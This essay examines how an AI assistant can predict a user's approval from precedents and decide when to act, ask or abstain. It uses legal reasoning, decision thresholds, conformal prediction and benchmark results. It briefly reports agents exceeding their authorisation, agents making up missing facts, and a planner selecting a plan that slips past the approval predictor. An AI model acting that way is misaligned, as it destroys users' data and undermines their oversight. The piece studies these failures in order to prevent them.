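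Scott Brewer (1996) also accepts that analogies involve rules, but he includes discovering the rule as part of the reasoning. A judge looks at decided cases and proposes a rule that could explain them. She then checks whether there are good reasons for the rule and revises it if necessary before applying it to the new case. In their account of determination rules, Davies and Russell explain how to use a list of relevant features but only outline how to discover one. Mara's assistant might guess from the lease and the salary sheet that harm to other people matters, then check this guess against her other decisions and any reasons she has given.

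Cass Sunstein emphasises that people can agree about particular cases and the modest principles that connect them without sharing a deeper theory. Determination rules allow for this. Mara and her business partner could agree that copies and reliance settle whether to delete a file while disagreeing about why those features matter. But people who agree about past cases may still disagree about new ones. If Mara kept the lease because her partner relied on it, and her partner wanted to keep it because it was a signed legal document, they may disagree about unsigned invoices.

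Alexander also objects to using principles based on past cases. If some of the decisions were mistaken, a principle that fits all of them will be mistaken too, so it is unclear why a judge should follow it instead of deciding the new case on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a common reply, that an imperfect principle can still have some force if it makes the best sense of existing law. For approvals, whether such a principle is useful depends on what the assistant is predicting. A principle that fits Mara's hurried clicks may predict her next click well, but it could repeat her mistakes if the assistant is trying to predict what she would endorse afterwards.

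Grant Lamond, who wrote that entry, argues elsewhere that precedents don't create rules. In his view, a later court must accept that the earlier decision correctly balanced the reasons on the facts of that case, but new facts can add reasons that change the balance. *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens, 2016) also rejects rule-based theories.

The practice of distinguishing supports Lamond's view. In the entry's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property he was holding for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient must return it because she paid nothing for it. A later court could let another recipient keep such property if she had relied on it when taking on another commitment, such as a loan, even though the earlier ruling contained no such exception. The later ruling must include all the earlier ruling's conditions and be consistent with its result.

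In terms of determination, the later court has found that F was incomplete. A defender of rules could describe this as amending a rule, so the example doesn't settle the dispute. But if Lamond is right that new cases can always introduce new reasons, nobody can be sure that F is complete, and no single precedent can strictly prove the next decision. The lease then supports the more cautious prediction that Mara will refuse unless the invoices involve a consideration that was absent from the lease decision.

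Someone who rejects analogy as a form of proof can still value comparing cases. The same entry cites Sherwin's work on the indirect benefits of the practice, such as exposing judges to a wider variety of facts and to other judges' views. Similarly, reading the lease record could prompt the assistant to check whether anyone relies on the invoices, even if the lease proves nothing about them.

Mara's past decisions don't bind her the way precedent may bind a court. Frederick Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* distinguishes legal precedent, which binds judges even when they disagree with it, from analogies that help people make the best decision now.

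### Several rules can fit the same record

Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents, because both guide decisions about new cases and limit the possible answers. Both may also be extended to a new case in several equally plausible ways. Judges then consider justice, policy or principle, and Caputo argues that AI alignment, which tries to make models follow human requests and values, faces a similar problem. He draws on Sunstein's account of analogy and on Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret law through its underlying principles.

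Mara's five decisions fit two different rules. One is that she refuses when someone else would lose something. The other is that she refuses requests about formal business records, if the lease and the salary sheet count as formal and the meeting agenda doesn't. Both rules predict that she would refuse to delete the invoices. The first also predicts that she would refuse to delete the only copies of her partner's holiday photos, because he would lose them, but the second doesn't, because they aren't business records.

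Choosing between these rules means choosing which features belong in F. To do this, the assistant needs either a case where the rules give different answers or an explanation from Mara.

Unlike a judge's ruling, an assistant's guess about which rule applies sets no precedent, and it may be that nobody knows which rule its prediction follows. Two possible rules could agree on hundreds of routine requests before a request came up on which they disagreed.

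### Average accuracy and a single case

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken warn against treating a model's average accuracy as the probability that it is right about a particular case. Suppose that 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian. If we know only that a man's name is Giovanni, 80% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that he is Italian. If we then learn that he has a Dutch surname, we can no longer simply use that figure. A judge likewise always knows more about the case before her than the outcome a program predicts.

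In an invented test, an assistant predicts approval 1,000 times and is right 930 times.

| Type of request | Predicted approvals | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would destroy an only copy that someone relies on | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All others | 950 | 910 | 96% |
| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

When the assistant predicts whether deleting Mara's invoices would be approved, the relevant figure is closer to 40% than to 93%. Even 40% applies only if nothing else known about her request changes the probability. This assumption resembles a determination rule, except that the known features must determine the probability of approval rather than the decision itself.

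Bex and Prakken conclude that if judges aim to do justice in each individual case, these predictions are irrelevant to their decisions. They think a prediction's explanation could be useful if it gives legally meaningful reasons. Calling the predictions irrelevant goes too far if it means that averages provide no evidence about individuals. A Dutch surname changes the probability that Giovanni is Italian, but his first name is still some evidence. Bex and Prakken's objection is stronger against using an overall score without adjusting for what else is known.

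They accept that averages can be a reasonable basis for decisions when the aim is to reduce errors overall. A bank that wants to limit its total losses on loans may rely on statistics about groups of customers, while each customer wants the bank to consider her particular circumstances. Mara might similarly accept a low average error rate for archiving newsletters, because she can easily restore one. That average would not reassure her much if one of the errors destroyed the only copies of her invoices.

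### Conditions for relying on a past approval

Most of the conditions in the table cover features that are easy to leave out of a list of relevant facts, such as who made the decision, what question they answered and how much was at stake. The final condition covers how the new case arose, because a system that searches for high predicted approval also tends to select cases where it overestimates approval. The conditions apply to predicting approval from an earlier approval. To predict refusal from an earlier refusal, the stakes should be at least as high, the action at least as hard to reverse, and the new case should have no additional factor in its favour.

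| Condition | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant features are known and recorded | Compare decisions on different cases with the same features, and check whether they agree about as often as repeated answers to one request | The log records "delete 40 e-mails" but not who relies on them |
| The judge and the standard are the same | Check who made the earlier decision, when, and under what policy | Mara's partner approved the earlier deletion, or Mara approved it before a new rule required her to keep the files |
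| The kind of approval is the same | Compare the question the person answered with the one the system is predicting, including what the person knew | Mara's quick yes to "Delete old files?" serves as evidence of what she would endorse after learning the consequences |
| The stakes are no higher and the action is no harder to reverse | Compare the worst likely result of each action and check whether someone could undo it | Mara allowed the assistant to move files to a recoverable bin, and it now proposes to erase them permanently |
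| The new case has no additional opposing factor | List everything that counts against the new action and check whether each factor was present in the precedent | The assistant cites the newsletters, which nobody relied on, as grounds for deleting invoices that the accountant needs |
| The system didn't select the new case for its high score | Count the options the system compared, and test its accuracy on the options it selects instead of on random ones | The assistant drafts 100 plans and picks one that scores well because the predictor didn't recognise "retire the invoices" as deletion |

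## When the record does not settle the case: asking and abstaining

If a past approval fails one of these conditions, the assistant can act on a weaker prediction, ask Mara, or leave the invoices alone. The best choice depends on how likely she is to approve, how much a mistake would harm her, and how much a question would inconvenience her.

### The ask-or-act threshold

Suppose a question costs Mara c and always reveals what she wants, an action she doesn't approve of costs her h, and p is the probability that she approves. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)h, while asking costs c. Acting is therefore better only if (1 − p)h < c, which means

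p > 1 − c/h.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes expected loss if the estimate of p is accurate.

If Mara needs half a minute to answer a question and ten minutes to recover deleted newsletters, h is 20 times c and the threshold is 95%. If she would need eight hours and twenty minutes to reconstruct the invoices, h is 1,000 times c and the threshold is 99.9%. The rule applies only to actions that Mara has allowed the assistant to take based on a prediction, because a high p does not amount to permission.

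Leaving the invoices alone also causes a loss, m, if she would have wanted them gone. The expected loss is pm, so leaving them alone is better than asking when p < c/m. If h is 20 times c and m is 5 times c, the assistant should act when p is above 95%, ask when it is between 20% and 95%, and leave the invoices alone when it is below 20%. *CATWAY* (2026) uses this kind of three-way rule for robots, with the robot asking whenever two options tie.

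Real answers aren't always reliable. In Yan's experiment, people sometimes approved requests of a kind they had just said they would never allow. Let e be the chance that Mara says yes by reflex to something she wouldn't endorse. The expected loss from asking is then c + (1 − p)eh, and the threshold for acting without asking becomes 1 − c/[(1 − e)h]. If h is 20 times c, a 50% chance of a reflexive yes lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%. Acting is no safer, but the threshold falls because asking now prevents only half of the mistakes.

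*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a similar calculation that allows for unhelpful and wrong answers. In its worked example, a robot that diagnoses its own failures correctly 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80% accuracy, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The calculation should use the robot's own accuracy, even if a better diagnostic program exists. Likewise, a less accurate assistant should ask Mara more often.

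A prediction that depends on several uncertain judgements is less certain than any one of them. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of a voice assistant that is 95% sure that someone is addressing it, 95% sure who is speaking and 95% sure what they said. The chance that it is right about all three is only about 86%. Likewise, if an assistant takes 20 independent actions in a long task, each with a 95% chance of approval, Mara would approve all of them only 36% of the time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore sets a robot's threshold for asking based on whether complete tasks succeed, instead of judging each action separately.

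### How many precedents a threshold needs

Suppose Mara has approved all n requests comparable to a new one, meaning that they meet the conditions for relying on a past approval. If her true refusal rate for such requests is r, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

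A bound of 5% therefore requires about 60 precedents, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. A single refusal among them raises the number needed by more than half.

| What the assistant requires | To support 95% approval | To support 99.9% approval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound, no refusals | 59 precedents | 2,995 precedents |
| 95% upper bound, one refusal | 93 precedents | About 4,740 precedents |
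| Average estimate, no refusals | 18 precedents | 998 precedents |

The last row uses a less cautious method, which starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely and estimates the chance of another approval as (n + 1)/(n + 2). This fits the ask-or-act rule better because the rule uses a probability rather than a worst case, but the estimate depends on that starting assumption.

By either method, counting precedents will rarely justify a high-stakes action. If Mara were asked once a week to approve destroying the only copy of something, she would need 19 years to make 998 decisions and 58 years to make 3,000. The judgements also have to be separate, so her approval for deleting 40 newsletters counts as one precedent.

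An argument about why she would approve can justify such an action. Suppose the assistant finds complete copies of the invoices in the accounting system and opens them. The accountant would then lose nothing, which removes the reason to expect a refusal, and a mistake would do much less harm because Mara could restore the files. This argument is only as strong as its premises. If the assistant is 98% sure that the copies are complete, and Mara would refuse if they weren't, p can't exceed 98%.

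The assistant can also change the action. Moving the invoices to an archive for a year would clear the inbox, and a mistake might then take ten minutes to fix instead of a working day, which would lower the threshold from 99.9% to 95%.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Counting comparable cases helps only if the assistant can tell when a new case has none. One check is the distance to the nearest precedent. The software measures how far each recorded case is from its nearest neighbour, then flags a new case if its distance to the nearest recorded case is greater than, say, 95% of those distances. This catches a request to sign a contract if the log contains only e-mail, but it misses the invoices if the software measures distance by wording.

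The record also doesn't clearly settle the case if the closest precedents have different outcomes, or if a search by wording and a search by relations support different decisions. A designer can train several models on different samples of the record and ask Mara when their predictions differ. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut.

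*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses a second model to reduce the number of questions. When the first model lists several possible translations of an instruction, the system keeps only those that are also on the second model's list, and asks a person if more than one remains. However, if each list leaves out the right translation 5% of the time, their overlap can leave it out up to 10% of the time.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

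Those lists come from conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible answers and limits how often the set misses the right one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes its use in KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023. The robot proceeds if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

For Mara, the method would start with, say, 99 requests that she has already decided and that the model never trained on. The software scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave her actual decision, so a high score means a bad prediction. To limit errors to 5%, it takes the 95th score in ascending order. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new request includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model predicts a 90% chance of approval, the set contains only "approve", and the assistant can act. At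 60%, the set contains both "approve" and "refuse", so the assistant asks.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, but not accurate probabilities from the model. Exchangeability means that all orderings of the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely, as they would be if someone had drawn all 100 at random from the same source. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

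This guarantee holds only on average across requests, so errors can be concentrated in the cases that matter. With a 5% error limit, if half of all sets contain both answers, every error falls in the other half, so up to 10% of the single answers could be wrong. If Mara refuses only 3% of requests, a system that always answers "approve" is wrong 3% of the time and meets the limit, although it gets every refusal wrong. A designer can correct this by computing a separate cut-off from refusals alone, which requires at least 19 recorded refusals for a 5% limit. A 0.1% limit requires 999 cases, so conformal prediction can still require a long record.

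An unfamiliar case breaks exchangeability. If the 99 requests all concerned newsletters and photos, the invoice request wasn't drawn from the same source, and its score could fall anywhere. A change in Mara's standards also breaks exchangeability, as does picking the best-scoring of 100 plans.

Weighted versions of the method repair some of this by weighting each old case according to how common its kind is in the new setting compared with the old one. For example, an accounting firm might use freelancers' decisions as its record. If copies exist for 80% of the freelancers' requests but only 30% of the firm's, each case with a copy gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each case without one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. In a record of 100 cases, the 20 without copies would then carry 70% of the weight, so the cut-off would depend heavily on those 20 judgements.

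As with reweighted approval rates, this corrects only for a different mix of cases, not for a change in how people judge them. If a kind of case is missing from the record, the only safe set contains both answers. Other versions give recent judgements more weight, which helps when standards change gradually. But this weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much standards have changed, which the assistant doesn't know.

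*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tested conformal prediction with a simulated robot that follows instructions such as "pick up the yellow ball" in a small grid. The study scored each practice task by the model's worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. With a 95% target, a small language model without further training asked for help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised unnecessarily large prediction sets reduced it to 9.7%. Both trained versions completed 98.7% of the tasks correctly with help.

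The researchers then tried 80 tasks with new objects and a different grid, without recalibrating. Exchangeability no longer held, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the two versions still produced correct plans 95.1% and 98.1% of the time. Predictions can therefore stay accurate without the guarantee, though nobody can promise that they will. The change was mild compared with going from newsletters to invoices, because the kinds of task and the robot's six possible moves stayed the same.

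### Calibration on human decisions

A model could use its own confidence to decide when to ask if that confidence were calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If the assistant overestimates p by four points and acts when its estimate is above 95%, its actual threshold is 91%. At 91%, with h at 20 times c, the average loss from acting is 1.8c, compared with c from asking.

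DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films someone rated higher. The models predicted each decision, then chose whether to act on the prediction or leave the decision to a person. In one version, the models also received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases.

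With that information, GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither size nor model family explained such differences. The researchers then compared these results with how often the models handed over decisions without the information, to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate (80%) was close to its real accuracy (78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

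Telling the models that a wrong action was penalised four times as heavily as asking, so that they should act only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, helped most when they also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training raised a small Qwen model's share to almost 100%, even on the film task, which it had not trained on. But this model relied on the accuracy figure given in the prompt. When the researchers removed it, the model produced its own estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Models can therefore learn quite easily when to ask for a given p, but they still need a good estimate of p from another source.

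These confidence estimates come from the models' behaviour, not from what they stated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined stated confidence on difficult factual questions. As the penalty for errors rose, the models kept answering even when their stated confidence made abstaining the better choice. An assistant that says it is 70% sure may therefore act as if it were certain. Neither study measures whether stated confidence is calibrated on one person's approvals, and I wouldn't assume it is.

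A designer can instead test a confidence score against human judgements and use the results to choose a cut-off for abstaining. Jung, Brahman and Choi did this in *Trust or Escalate* (2024) for models that judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Cheaper models judge first and pass uncertain comparisons to stronger ones. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. Higher accuracy can require abstaining far more often. The permission predictor had to leave 74.1% of cases undecided to reach 94.4% accuracy.

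### Tests of asking for help

Even a good threshold doesn't help an agent that fails to notice something is missing. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps. Each task requires the agent to clarify an instruction, report that it is impossible, get confirmation, or do several of these. In one, a user is shopping for his brother, who often forgets to mention items. The agent should notice that the money the brother sent doesn't match the total, and ask before ordering.

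The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, compared with 78.1% when it had the user's answers from the start and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. In failed tasks, agents had asked only 37–40% of the necessary questions. Some didn't notice that information was missing, and others noticed but made it up.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask for them, but received an answer only if its question was about a missing fact. The table shows the database tasks.

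| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The drop looks steep because an agent had to recover every missing fact to solve a task. An agent that finds each of four facts 61% of the time, independently, finds all four only 14% of the time in one attempt, and these models had three attempts. Still, every model missed many gaps that a single question would have filled.

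Most of those gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone. Mara's assistant should similarly find out who uses the invoices before it decides whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, and it got better at both asking and solving tasks. The improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

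Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the rates may be out of date. The tasks also mostly concern missing facts. The confirmation tasks in AppWorld-UL are the closest to Mara's situation, but their users have usually stated a condition for checking back, such as a price increase. Mara has given no such instruction about invoices.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of delegated tasks in its test, AuthorizationBench. The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. This suggests that asking first could help, but it doesn't prove that asking made the difference.

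### The cost of a question

The threshold treats c as fixed, but each question also affects how carefully Mara answers the next one. An assistant that asks about every newsletter wastes half a minute each time and makes her more likely to say yes to the invoices by reflex, which makes the necessary questions less useful. c also differs between people. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent, yet 22.4% of the practitioners they surveyed refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

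Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how someone can undo the action, with stronger warnings when nobody can. For Mara, a good prompt might be "Permanently delete 40 invoices? I found no other copies, and your accountant opened them last month." It takes longer to read than "Delete 40 old invoices?" but gives her the two facts her answer probably depends on. Including a third option, such as moving the invoices to the archive, would spare her a second question.

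If one answer would cover k similar requests, and the assistant would otherwise make the same mistake k times, asking is worthwhile unless p exceeds 1 − c/(kh). With h at 20 times c, ten such requests raise the threshold from 95% to 99.5%. Agents seem to neglect this benefit. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether eight leading agents ask for standing rules they will need in later sessions. Having the missing rules raised accuracy on later tasks by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points, but the agents acquired few of them, even when the researchers prompted or forced them to ask. The users and their rules were synthetic, so the gain for real people could be much smaller.

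### Storing answers and retiring them

An answer can make later questions unnecessary only if the assistant knows which other cases it covers. If Mara refuses the invoice deletion, a log entry that reads "delete invoices: no" would make the assistant too cautious about duplicates and wouldn't protect the accountant's other files. Recording which cases her refusal covers would avoid both mistakes.

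| Field | Invented entry | Use in later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question as shown | Permanently delete 40 invoices, no other copies, accountant uses them | Shows what Mara knew when she answered |
| Decision | Refused | |
| Reason, in her words | "Ana needs them for the tax return" | Extends the refusal to other files Ana needs |
| Scope | Permanent deletion only; archiving is fine | Prevents unnecessary questions about archiving |
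| Duration | Until Ana files the return | Tells the assistant when to ask again |
| Date and replacement | 7 October; not replaced | Stops an old answer from competing with a newer one |

The assistant should ask for the reason and scope only when they would affect later decisions, because each extra detail makes the question more work to answer. It can also suggest them itself ("Shall I keep everything Ana uses until she files?") so that Mara only has to confirm or correct them.

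*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tests whether an assistant's memory stays within such limits. It counts scope leakage, where the memory returns an entry in a situation the entry doesn't cover, and supersession leakage, where it returns an entry that a later one has replaced. The paper's system, Tenure, checks each entry's owner, scope and status before giving it to the model, and it passed all 89 test cases. Other systems often found the right entry but returned many others with it. The same researchers designed the test and Tenure, so the results are better evidence of the problem than of how well Tenure would work elsewhere.

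The best time to retire a precedent is when its reason ends. Once Ana files the return, the refusal no longer predicts much, however recent it is. A new policy, a new accountant or a contrary decision by Mara should also trigger a review. Entries without a recorded reason need a time limit instead, and it should be shorter when the stakes are higher. Suppose one in ten of Mara's standing approvals turns into a refusal each year. Even if an approval was certain to be right when Mara gave it, the chance that it still holds drops below 95% after about six months and below 99.9% after three and a half days. An approval from a few months ago can therefore be good enough for sending newsletters but far too old for anything irreversible.

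Approvals should usually lapse sooner than refusals, because Mara can lose the files if the assistant acts on an outdated approval, while an outdated refusal leaves her with an extra question or some clutter. A lapsed approval can stay in the record as evidence, but the assistant should ask before acting on it. To keep routine approvals current, the assistant could ask about one newsletter request in fifty even when it is sure of the answer.
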